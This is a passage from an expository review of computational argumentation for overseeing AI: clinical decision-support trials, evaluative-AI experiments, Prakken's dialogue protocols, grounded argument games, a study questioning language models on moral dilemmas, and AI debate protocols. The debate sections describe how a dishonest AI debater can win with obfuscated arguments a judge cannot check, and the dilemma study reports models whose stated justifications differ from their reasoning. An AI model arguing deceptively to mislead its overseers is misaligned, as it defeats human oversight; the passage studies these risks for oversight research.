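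Rewriting a description is the more convincing of the two repairs because it fixes a misunderstanding that anyone can identify. Adjusting scores until a treatment drops just below the threshold is closer to working backwards from the desired verdict, and a clinician with a mistaken view could do that just as easily.

If similar patients share one argument graph, a mistaken change made for one patient affects them all. For example, if a surgeon weakens an objection to surgery because her own patient is unusually fit, the objection also becomes weaker for frail patients. She should add an argument that applies only to unusually fit patients, or make an exception for her patient without changing the shared graph. Someone has to decide whether an objection concerns the individual case or the general rule.

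A hospital could also rerun past cases before it accepts a change, and review every recommendation that would change. If only base scores have changed, rerunning the cases takes almost no computation, because the program already has the facts about each patient. Checking a new description of a fact takes more computation, because the model has to read the old cases again.

### Systems tested with clinicians and records

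Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023), in *ROAD2H*, tested an argumentation system with doctors. It helps lung specialists treat chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in people who also have heart or kidney disease. A treatment recommended for one illness can be bad for another. For instance, the lung guideline recommends inhalers containing a beta-agonist, a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

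The system uses a form of assumption-based argumentation to represent such conflicts, and turns each extension into a care plan. In this example, one plan includes the beta-agonist. Another replaces it with a different kind of inhaler and includes the warning about heart rhythm. Both include a pneumonia vaccine, which doesn't conflict with any other recommendation. The doctor then chooses between the plans, so the software doesn't have to select an extension.

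The researchers connected a prototype to a commercial system for patient records in Serbia. The pandemic prevented a planned trial in a clinic, so five specialists each worked through 20 simulated patients. They agreed with the system's assessment of severity 97 per cent of the time, but that assessment comes from a scoring rule in the guideline, so the figure is not evidence about the argumentation.

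The results for care plans are more relevant. The specialists accepted the plan unchanged in 71.7 per cent of cases, and in another 27.3 per cent they accepted it after removing two recommendations that were mistranslated into Serbian. It is encouraging that they rejected these, but a bad translation is easier to spot than bad medical reasoning. When the system ranked drug treatments, the doctors chose the top-ranked treatment in only 31.3 per cent of cases and the second in 33.3 per cent.

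They also chose the plan at the top of the screen 72 per cent of the time, although the plans were in no particular order. Its position might have influenced them, but in the published example the top plan contained the drug that the doctor had just selected, which would also explain the choice. Nobody compared the doctors' decisions with those of doctors who worked without the system, so high agreement doesn't show that the system helped.

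GAID, a diagnostic assistant for gynaecologists, has been tested on real cases, though only from past records. It holds tables of symptoms and diseases, and arguments from more specific information defeat those from less specific information. For example, a thin, green discharge makes the arguments for three infections stronger than those for the others. If the discharge is also frothy, only two of the three remain.

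Tanos, Yiangou and colleagues (2024), in *Gynaecological Artificial Intelligence Diagnostics (GAID) GAID and Its Performance as a Tool*, ran it on 50 randomly chosen patients and reported an average closeness of 0.87 to a senior consultant's diagnosis. They calculated closeness as

(*c* / *e*) × (137 − |*s* − *e*|) / 137

where *e* is the number of diseases the doctor suspected, *s* is the number the system suggested, *c* is the number they had in common, and 137 is the number of diseases the system covers. This barely penalises long lists. If the doctor suspected one disease and GAID suggested 15, including the right one, it would still score 0.90. A busy doctor might find such a list useless. The score also treats the consultant as correct, so it couldn't show GAID catching a mistake the consultant had made.

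Other systems address patients. *EQRbot* (Castagna, Garton and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that explains treatment advice to people with chronic conditions. It uses an argumentation scheme, which is a common pattern of reasoning listed with the critical questions that can defeat it. In this scheme, the argument is that acting on an expert's opinion will lead to a good result. A patient can ask whether the expert is trustworthy, or whether other experts agree. The paper presents the chatbot's design and analyzes its algorithm, but does not test whether patients make better choices.

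Some decision-support systems have been used in clinics, but the evidence from that use isn't specific to argumentation. In 2011 the Royal Free hospital in London was trying out MATE, a system that gives treatment suggestions and their sources to teams discussing breast cancer patients, according to *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*. A later review, *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes*, includes seven studies in which such teams used computer tools to check or support their use of guidelines. Two found that agreement with guidelines rose after teams began using the tools, though that wouldn't show that patients did better. The other five found that disagreements persisted in some situations.

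Work in law and forecasting has focused on the models' output. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a method by Gray and colleagues that gives language models argumentation schemes to follow, so that their legal arguments take a valid form. A lawyer would have to check the content too, because an argument with a valid form can still rest on a misread precedent. In 2025, Gorur, Rago and Toni adapted the ArgLLM approach to judge whether future events will happen. Forecasting has an advantage over medicine as a testing ground, because researchers can eventually check the scores against what happened.

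### Do arguments for and against help people catch mistakes?

To test whether arguments help people catch mistakes, researchers need to include cases in which the AI is wrong and compare several ways of presenting its advice. The best evidence comes from research on *evaluative AI*, an approach that Tim Miller proposed in 2023. Most decision-support systems recommend an answer and give reasons for it. People may fix on that answer, or dismiss it, without thinking much about the alternatives. An evaluative system instead shows evidence for and against each option and lets the person choose.

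Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this with 302 members of the public, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. A simple statistical model supplied the evidence. It measured how strongly a feature *x*, such as the age of the house, supports a hypothesis *h*, such as a high price:

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*) ]

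A positive number counts for the hypothesis and a negative one against it. Each person judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about six of them.

| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong (%) | Chose the AI's answer when it was right (%) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence about it | 73.9 | 82.2 | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54.2 | 58.8 | 0.295 |
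| Evidence about all three answers, with no recommendation | 53.3 | 75.6 | 0.267 |

Just hiding the recommendation stopped many people from choosing the AI's wrong answers, but it also turned them away from right ones. With evidence about every option, people avoided just as many wrong answers and kept most of the right ones. The gap between how often people chose the AI's right answers and how often they chose its wrong ones shows how well they told good advice from bad. It was 22 points with all the evidence and 8 points with the standard recommendation. The three groups took about the same time.

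The benefit was limited, since people still chose the AI's wrong answer more than half the time. For one house, the correct answer was high, but all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant in a follow-up study chose medium. Showing both sides can't help if the system has found no evidence for the correct answer.

A second experiment found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The table gives the average Brier score for each group.

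| Help from the AI | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 |

The version with the buttons, which was closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Only 63 per cent of the people who used this version opened the evidence in every round. People helped by the AI also mentioned fewer of the strangers' characteristics when they explained their estimates, which suggests that they thought less for themselves.

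The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues showed people the evidence, whereas people in Kornowicz's last group had to ask for it. Kornowicz's AI was only slightly better than people working alone, with a Brier score of 0.178 against their 0.200, so even perfect use of its advice might not have helped much. Kornowicz also measured overall accuracy rather than how often people resisted a wrong recommendation. The study by Le and colleagues is better evidence on that point, though it covers a single task and its AI was wrong unusually often.

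People find it hard to tell good advice from bad in other settings too. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. They switched 48 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. Reading both sides of an argument takes effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

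Finding a flaw in an argument for one answer can also mislead people into accepting the other. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment on overseeing AI, participants could press a button to get an argument for either of two answers. The instructions warned them that a bad argument for one answer doesn't make the other correct, and a quiz checked that they had understood. A tool for doctors or loan officers would need a similar warning, because a person who refutes one argument against a treatment may feel that the treatment is justified.

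### Ranking the options with an argument graph

The evidence in these experiments was a list of features, each counting for or against an answer. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such lists with weighted argument graphs, in which pieces of evidence can also support or attack one another. In the paper's medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. A doctor could then dispute the step from a cough to asthma without disputing the step from asthma to an inhaler. The system uses a gradual semantics to compute the strength of each treatment, then ranks the treatments by strength.

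The paper lists seven principles for such a ranking. Existing formulas satisfy four of them, including that new evidence for an option never lowers its rank. It is unclear whether they satisfy a fifth, robustness, which means that small changes in the evidence don't reshuffle the ranking. Robustness matters a good deal because the base scores are rough estimates. The last two principles are that people can understand and contest the ranking. The paper sets out a position and a research programme, and reports no experiment with users.

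Ranking the options may undo some of the benefit of withholding a recommendation. Many people will treat the first item as the system's advice, even though Yin and colleagues say that the ranking isn't a final decision. A ranking can also hide that every option is poor. In their example, each treatment starts with a score of 0.5. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics both fall to 0.40 and a bronchodilator to 0.31, so the evidence counts against all three, yet two share first place. The display should at least show the final strengths next to the starting scores.

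The system could also show the ranking only after the doctor has made a provisional choice. Le and colleagues review earlier studies in which this order made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. In studies with radiologists, though, it also made them less likely to use the advice when the AI was more accurate than they were.

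## Rules for a formal dialogue

A decision can depend on the order in which a doctor and a program state their views and on who has to answer whom, but an argument graph doesn't record either. *Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025) treats argumentation as both a form of reasoning and a form of dialogue. Dialogue needs its own rules, called a *dialogue protocol*. These specify which moves each party may make, which earlier moves a reply may address, how each move changes the speaker's commitments, when the dialogue ends, and who has won.

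The right rules depend on what the dialogue is for. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, uses a classification by the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who distinguish six types:

| Type | Aim | Example from the loan dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Resolve a difference of opinion | Did the applicant's break count against her? |
| Negotiation | Resolve a conflict of interest by making a deal | Would she accept a smaller loan? |
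| Information seeking | Pass on information | Which documents does the bank accept? |
| Deliberation | Decide what to do | How should the bank treat parental leave from now on? |
| Inquiry | Increase knowledge and agreement | When exactly was she away? |
| Quarrel | Fight with words | Each side calls the other a liar. |

If the bank offers a lower interest rate in return for dropping the complaint, the offer is legitimate in a negotiation but irrelevant in a persuasion dialogue, because it gives no reason to think the refusal was right. Real conversations drift from one type of dialogue to another, so an overseer reading a transcript should check that the parties were still discussing the original question when one of them conceded.

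In a persuasion dialogue, the *proponent* defends a claim and the *opponent* doubts it. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the proponent wins only if the opponent concedes the claim, and the opponent wins only if the proponent retracts it. In conflict resolution, people can lose without giving in, as when a court convicts a suspect who still maintains his innocence. AI debate is like a court in this respect, because a judge decides who wins.

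### Moves and commitments

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) sets out a protocol with five kinds of move. Each move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other party and either attacks it or surrenders to it.

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a statement | Ask why | Concede the statement |
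| Ask why | Give an argument for the statement | Retract the statement |
| Argue | Ask why a premise holds, or give an argument that defeats this one | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede | none | none |
| Retract | none | none |

Each party also has a public record of *commitments*, the statements that party can be held to. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's record, and retracting it removes it. Giving an argument adds its premises and conclusion. Asking why a statement holds does not change the record. An optional rule requires each party's commitments to stay consistent.

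A speaker can be committed to a claim without believing it. For example, a suspect who maintains his innocence is committed to it even if he knows he is guilty. This makes commitments useful for overseeing AI systems, since an overseer can hold a model to what it has said without first finding out what it believes.

Other protocols assign commitments differently. In Mackenzie's 1979 system, a claim commits the listener as well as the speaker until the listener challenges it. Under this rule, an applicant who overlooked a sentence in a long letter from the bank would be committed to it. Walton and Krabbe separate assertions from concessions and require only assertions to be defended when challenged, so a participant can grant a point for the sake of argument without having to prove it.

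Some recent systems of language models keep similar records. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) give each model a structured list of its assumptions, evidence and claims, with a strength for each. The model edits the list item by item, no claim may be stronger than its weakest support, and a retracted claim no longer counts. An auditor can therefore see what a model retracted and when. However, a model can raise its overall score by adding mediocre claims, because the score is the average strength of the *n* active claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1). One claim of 0.9 gives a position a score of 0.45, while four claims of 0.6 give it 0.48.

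### Who is winning?

Under Prakken's protocol, the loan dispute could go as follows, with the applicant as proponent:

| Move | Replies to | Status of her opening claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The applicant claims that the break does not count against her. | | in |
| 2. The bank asks why. | 1 | out |
| 3. She argues *b*: it was parental leave, and parental leave does not count. | 2 | in |
| 4. The bank concedes that parental leave does not count. | 3 | in |
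| 5. The bank argues *c*: nothing documents the leave. | 3 | out |
| 6. She argues *d*: her employer's letter documents it. | 5 | in |

A move is *in* if the other party has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is *out*, and it is *out* otherwise. A move that nobody has attacked is therefore *in*. A party that concedes one premise of an argument has not surrendered to the whole argument. The proponent is winning whenever the opening claim is *in*.

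Prakken defines a current winner so that the parties can stop at any time and still have a result. Real dialogues rarely end with one side giving in, because one side can always keep asking for further reasons until the other gets tired.

But the stopping rule can decide the case. In a stricter version of the protocol, every reply must be able to change the status of the opening claim, and the turn passes as soon as the speaker takes the lead. Whoever made the last attack is therefore always ahead. If the bank's complaints procedure closed after move 5, the bank would win, even though the applicant had the letter ready to present. A fairer rule would end the dialogue only when the party who is behind has had a chance to reply and has nothing to add.

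The stricter version keeps a dialogue focused, but it tests only where a move fits in the structure, so an argument that someone owes money because the earth is round could pass. The explicit reply structure also rules out some useful questioning. In one of Prakken's examples, a witness says that a suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student and whether it was the summer holiday, and only then points out that students are away in the summer. The first two questions don't attack anything when the prosecutor asks them, so the protocol doesn't allow them. Older systems allow such questions, but they also let people wander off the subject. That freedom is probably worth the loss of focus when the AI system being questioned might be hiding something.

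Concessions are risky too. After move 4, the bank can no longer attack the premise that parental leave does not count. If the bank's terms exempt only leave of up to a year, it has lost a sound objection by conceding too hastily.

The premises on record can also fail to support the current winner. Suppose the applicant says in *b* that her leave was for a son born in October, and the letter in *d* says the leave ran from March to September. Neither statement is suspicious alone, but together they suggest that it was not parental leave. If the bank doesn't connect them, she wins, even though her own premises count against her. Prakken proves that in a finite dialogue without surrenders, the winner matches the grounded extension if the parties have made every counterargument that the premises on record allow. A busy bank employee is unlikely to make them all.

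Some other researchers decide the winner by having a program work out what follows from the unchallenged premises. Prakken finds it more natural to build the logic into the rules, since the dialogue then looks more like human argument. For oversight, it makes sense to do both whenever a program can read the premises, because the program might detect the problem with the dates.

### A game for grounded semantics

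If the parties only exchange arguments, and the graph is fixed in advance, the connection between dialogue and logic becomes exact. The *argument game* for grounded semantics has four rules:

1. The proponent opens with the argument to be tested.
2. The players take turns, and each plays one argument that attacks the argument the other has just played.
3. The proponent may not repeat an argument, but the opponent may.
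4. A player who cannot move loses.

Prakken gives the game without the third rule, which many versions add so that a dispute cannot go round in circles forever.

In the original loan dispute, the applicant opens with *b*, the claim that the break was parental leave. Only *c* attacks *b*, so the bank plays *c*, the claim that nothing documents the leave. She plays *d*, the employer's letter. Nothing attacks *d*, so the bank has no reply and she wins. If the bank is the proponent and opens with *a*, the refusal, she plays *b*, the bank plays *c*, she plays *d*, and the bank loses again.

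*Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* defines a *winning strategy* as a plan that wins whatever the other player does. The central theorem is that, in a finite graph, the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension.

The reason is that one computes the grounded extension in rounds, with the unattacked arguments entering in round 1. Suppose the proponent opens with an argument that entered in round 5. Whichever attacker the opponent plays, some argument from round 4 or earlier attacks it, since otherwise the opening argument could not have entered in round 5. The proponent plays that argument and answers every later attack the same way. The round numbers keep falling, so the proponent never has to repeat an argument and eventually reaches one from round 1, which the opponent cannot attack. In the loan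 dispute, *b* entered in round 2 and *d* in round 1.

Suppose the proponent opens with an argument outside the grounded extension. This argument must have an attacker that nothing in the extension attacks, since otherwise the extension would defend the argument and contain it. The opponent plays that attacker. Any argument the proponent plays in reply must also lie outside the extension, so the opponent can respond the same way. The opponent therefore always has a reply, and in a finite graph the proponent eventually runs out of arguments to play.

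The proof also shows that a successful defence never relies on the argument it is defending. This property is called strong admissibility, and Caminada's *Strong Admissibility Revisited* shows that it is vital to discussion games for grounded semantics.

Winning one exchange is much weaker evidence that an argument is in the grounded extension than having a winning strategy for it. Suppose the bank also has an argument *k*: the leave lasted fourteen months, and leave of more than a year counts as a break. Nothing attacks *k*, and *k* attacks *b*. If the bank plays *c*, the applicant answers with *d* and wins, but only because the bank chose badly. She has no reply to *k*, so she has no winning strategy for *b*, and *b* is not in the grounded extension.

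A winning strategy is a tree with a branch for every attack the opponent could make and only one reply to each. A transcript shows a single path through the tree, so an overseer who sees the proponent win should ask which attacks the opponent did not try. Even a complete tree covers only the attacks in the graph, so it leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

The rules also affect what a win establishes. In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, Caminada and Podlaszewski present another game, in which the proponent tries to persuade a maximally sceptical opponent. In this game, a single win is enough to show that an argument is in the grounded extension, but the proponent may need the opponent's cooperation to win.

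Losing also needs careful interpretation, because it shows only that the defended argument is not in the grounded extension. The argument may be either out or undecided. In the version of the dispute where the letter may be forged, the applicant plays *b* and then *d*, and the bank replies to *d* with *e*, that the letter is forged. She plays *f*, that it is genuine, and the bank repeats *e*. She may not repeat *f*, so she loses. To find out whether *b* is out or undecided, one has to play the game for its attackers as well. The only attacker is *c*, and the bank loses when it defends *c*, again because of the disagreement over the letter. So *b* is undecided, as the earlier calculation found.

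### Schemes and critical questions

The game takes the possible attacks as given. Argumentation schemes help people find them by supplying *critical questions*, like those that a patient could put to the chatbot described earlier. One of the simplest schemes is the argument from a position to know:

- **Premise:** The source is in a position to know about a certain subject.
- **Premise:** The source says that a particular statement about that subject is true.
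- **Conclusion:** The statement is presumably true.

It has three critical questions:

1. Is the source really in a position to know whether the statement is true?
2. Is the source honest and reliable?
3. Did the source actually say it?

Argument *d* follows this scheme, with the employer as the source. The third question covers both the possibility that the letter is forged and the employee's note discussed earlier, in which the employer never mentioned leave. Atkinson and colleagues describe critical questions as a sort of checklist. Even a judge who knows little about a subject can go through a checklist, which is a large part of its appeal for oversight.

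A protocol still has to specify who must answer each question. Under Prakken's rules, if the bank asserts that the letter is forged, the applicant can ask why, and the allegation is then out until the bank gives some evidence. This improves on the plain graph, where an unsupported allegation was enough to leave the whole case undecided. But the bank could instead ask how anyone knows that the employer wrote the letter, which would put the burden of proof on the applicant. One remedy Prakken mentions is to let a third party reverse the burden, so that whoever challenges a statement has to argue against it.

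### Questioning models about moral dilemmas

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, use schemes to test whether language models can defend their answers to moral questions. They chose 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer from an existing collection, so they could not mark the answers right or wrong. They scored how well each model defended its answer instead. The test has four phases:

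1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers keep the reasoning that came before it separate from the justification that the model presents to the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each of the two texts and rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The original model answers the questions about each text.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently score the defence.

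The judges ask whether the claims in each answer are reasonable to believe, relevant, and enough to support the conclusion. They then score the whole defence on similar criteria, and it fails if it gets the lowest score on any of them.

Nine models took the test. It produced 6,778 sets of scores, two for each of 3,389 defences.

| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Failures (%) | Different scheme in reasoning and justification (%) |
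|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0 | not measured |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3 | 23.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6 | 42.0 |

For all eight models that Henselmans and colleagues could check, the scheme in the reasoning differed from the scheme in the justification in at least 20 per cent of cases. They left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning. A single model assigned all the labels, and a text can fit more than one scheme, so some of the differences may be noise. However, random noise would not explain why arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications, while arguments that weigh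 actions against values became less common.

Critical questions belong to a particular scheme, so a person who contests a decision after seeing only the justification may ask the wrong ones.

All eight models also defended their reasoning better than their justification. The gap was small, at 0.02 to 0.04 on most criteria, and the design may explain part of it. A model was given both texts when it defended its reasoning, but only the justification when it defended that. The reasoning was also usually longer, which gave the judges more to work with. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's reasoning text was shorter than its justification and still did better. But that text was a summary written by the provider's system, as was Gemini's, so the result for these two models is weak evidence about the reasoning itself.

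### What the judges can and cannot measure

The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, and a person settled the rest. That is less impressive than it sounds, because only 18 per cent of defences failed overall, and two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time. The judges disagreed most on the defences of Claude (29 per cent) and Llama (30 per cent), which together accounted for about two-thirds of all failures. Some of Llama's defences failed because it tended to ignore the required answer format.

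People reviewed only the cases on which the judges disagreed, so they wouldn't have caught mistakes that both judges made. Both judges were also contestants, but there is little sign that they favoured themselves. They failed Claude's defences about equally often, and both found that GPT-5.4's hardly ever failed. Still, two language models may well favour the same style of argument. People could help settle this by scoring a random sample of the cases on which the judges agreed.

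The scoring also appears to penalise caution. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones, but they used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 50 per cent more often. Most models with low scores qualified their claims under questioning, and only 2.1 per cent of the sets of scores recorded a contradiction or an abandoned position. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't separate a justified qualification from an evasive one. An overseer wants a model to yield to good objections, so rewarding it for high scores on this test could teach it to be stubborn.

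A more basic limitation is that the test scores how well a model defends its verdict, not whether the verdict is true. This is partly a strength for moral dilemmas, because a model that reasons from duties and one that reasons from consequences can both do well. The test also catches defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. But a skilled advocate can defend a bad answer, and Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which frontier systems were more persuasive than expert human debaters.

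They conclude that their results count against the strong form of the claim that models only imitate moral reasoning, which predicts that the imitation would fail under questioning. The evidence for this is thin, since a fluent imitation might answer the questions just as well. A useful control would be to have models defend verdicts that nearly everyone rejects, because if the scores stayed high, the test would be measuring debating skill.

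The questioning is also less demanding than in Prakken's protocol, because the model answers one set of questions and nobody replies to its answers. In the loan dispute, the exchange would end as soon as the applicant produced a letter, before anyone could compare the dates.

### A model that asks and a person who answers

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) reverses the roles. A person sets out a position and a language model looks for problems in it. The position consists of commitments, which are statements the person asserts, and denials, which are statements the person rejects. When the model finds statements that don't seem to fit together, it proposes a *tension*. The person can retract or refine one of the statements, or contest the tension by saying that they don't conflict.

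Suppose a bank manager asserts that anyone who has not worked for six months has broken their employment, and denies that parental leave breaks employment. The model points out that some parental leave lasts more than six months. If the manager accepts this and adds an exception to the first statement, the system records that it is incoherent to assert the original statement while denying that parental leave breaks employment. If the manager disputes the conflict, the system adds nothing to its record of accepted inferences. Because the model can only propose inferences, a false alarm wastes little time.

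Allen's case study used a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from. The respondent had helped edit the family of standards that includes PROV-O. The model extracted ten commitments from the passage and raised seven challenges. Six of these matched problems the designers had faced, according to a later history based on 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences. The dialogue ended with 19 commitments and nine accepted inferences, and the respondent had retracted one commitment made during it.

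This is a good result for such a short text, but the respondent already knew the subject thoroughly, and Allen says the study did not test whether the system can reveal problems an expert has missed. The model's training data may also have included public discussions of the standard.

The formal results are weaker evidence. Allen, for example, reports that adding a premise cancels some of the recorded inferences, and interprets this as reflecting the designers' decisions. But the basic record contains only the exact combinations that the respondent accepted, apart from trivial cases in which a statement follows from itself, so adding almost any other statement, even an irrelevant one, would have the same effect.

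Giving the person the final say suits someone who wants to clarify their own views. It works less well in a dispute, because a manager who dislikes a tension can contest it and nobody rules on whether the manager is right. The person also has no say over tensions that the model never raises. Allen recognises this problem and leaves it to future work. One could measure it by planting contradictions in a position and counting how many the model finds.

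## AI debate compared with formal argument games

In Elenchus, a problem goes unnoticed if the questioning model doesn't raise it. AI debate assigns the questioning to a second AI system, which wins by finding problems. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem about how difficult a question a weak judge can settle through debate. The theorem has the same logical form as the grounded game, where the proponent needs a reply to every attack, but it covers disputes far too large to draw as a graph.

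### One path through a huge tree

In the theorem, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm instead of a human, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can answer only questions in P. If an AI system proposes a solution for the judge to check, the judge can answer questions in NP. In a debate, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply Bob could make, and each further turn adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply" condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on turns.

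Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
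| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is not prime, so she loses. However she splits a false total, at least one half is wrong, so Bob always has a winning choice. If she had said six and split it honestly, Bob would have had no winning choice. Four rounds are enough for 16 numbers, and 100 would be enough for more than 10³⁰.

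The judge in a debate can reach a decision after reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of simple logical steps called gates. Alice writes down the result of every gate, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge reads only Bob's choice, that gate's result and its two inputs. For *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. Bits are a poor measure of human effort, though, because a single disputed claim could take an expert all afternoon to check.

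AI debate is closely connected to formal argumentation, although the two have separate literatures. The tree of everything Alice and Bob could say in a debate of limited length can be drawn as a graph in which each statement is an argument that attacks the one before it. Each final statement that the judge would reject gets one more argument attacking it. Alice's opening answer is then in the grounded extension exactly when she can win the debate whatever Bob does. But with only two possible statements per turn, a debate of 100 turns gives a graph of more than 10³⁰ arguments, which is too big even for the fast method of computing the grounded extension. Debate instead tries to get the same answer from a single path through the tree.

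### How the two games differ

| | Argument game for grounded semantics | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A proponent and an opponent | Two AI systems, trained by playing against each other |
| Moves | An argument from a fixed graph that attacks the last one | Any short statement |
| End | One player has no move left | The debate reaches its limit, or a debater gives up |
| Winner | Whoever made the last argument | Whoever the judge prefers |
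| What settles the last move | Nothing in the graph attacks it | The judge checks it against the world or their own judgment |

Both games discourage changing the subject. In the holiday debate, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Alice then says "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues think Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. In the argument game, she couldn't make that move unless Hawaii attacked Bali.

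The last row of the table matters most for oversight. In the loan dispute, the applicant wins the argument game with her employer's letter because the graph contains no reply to it. A debate judge could phone the employer and reject the letter, even if the bank had never thought of forgery. This gives debate the link to the world that Kovařík and Carey found missing from argumentation frameworks, but it also makes the result depend on how reliable the judge's last check is. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

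### Arguments too long to check

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob can tell which half of the range was miscounted, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes that he can, but real AI systems have limited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered their complexity results only as analogies.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

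Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The debater then keeps splitting each range into smaller ones. An opponent who has to guess will almost always end up challenging a true statement.

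A judge could learn to distrust that trick, but the physics arguments were harder to recognise, and they are simple to make. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, about five of the subclaims will be false after ten rounds, and the debater needn't know which ones.

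Banning long arguments would also exclude honest ones. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest argument trees, each of which had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final claim to favour the honest side. They also argue that experts are often justifiably 90 per cent sure of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

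In an argument graph, the flawed step would be an unattacked node, just like a sound step, so the grounded extension would accept both.

### Three newer protocols

Since 2023, researchers have designed debate protocols for debaters with limited computing power. Each protocol guarantees that Bob can answer Alice with his limited computing power, but it restricts the arguments she can win with.

*Doubly-efficient debate* requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the honest side can always win with computation only slightly greater than the length of the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.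 Bob avoids the obfuscation problem because he can check every step himself.

The drawback is that the full argument has to exist. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is quite short.

Human judgments also vary, so the 2023 paper includes a version for uncertain judges. In its example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because its methods are clearly flawed. Alice estimates that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The guarantee depends on a number *K*. If each individual judgment's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final conclusion may shift by at most *K* times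 that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*² but doesn't depend on the argument's length. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, settling one objection would take about 20 million judgments. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce this a lot.

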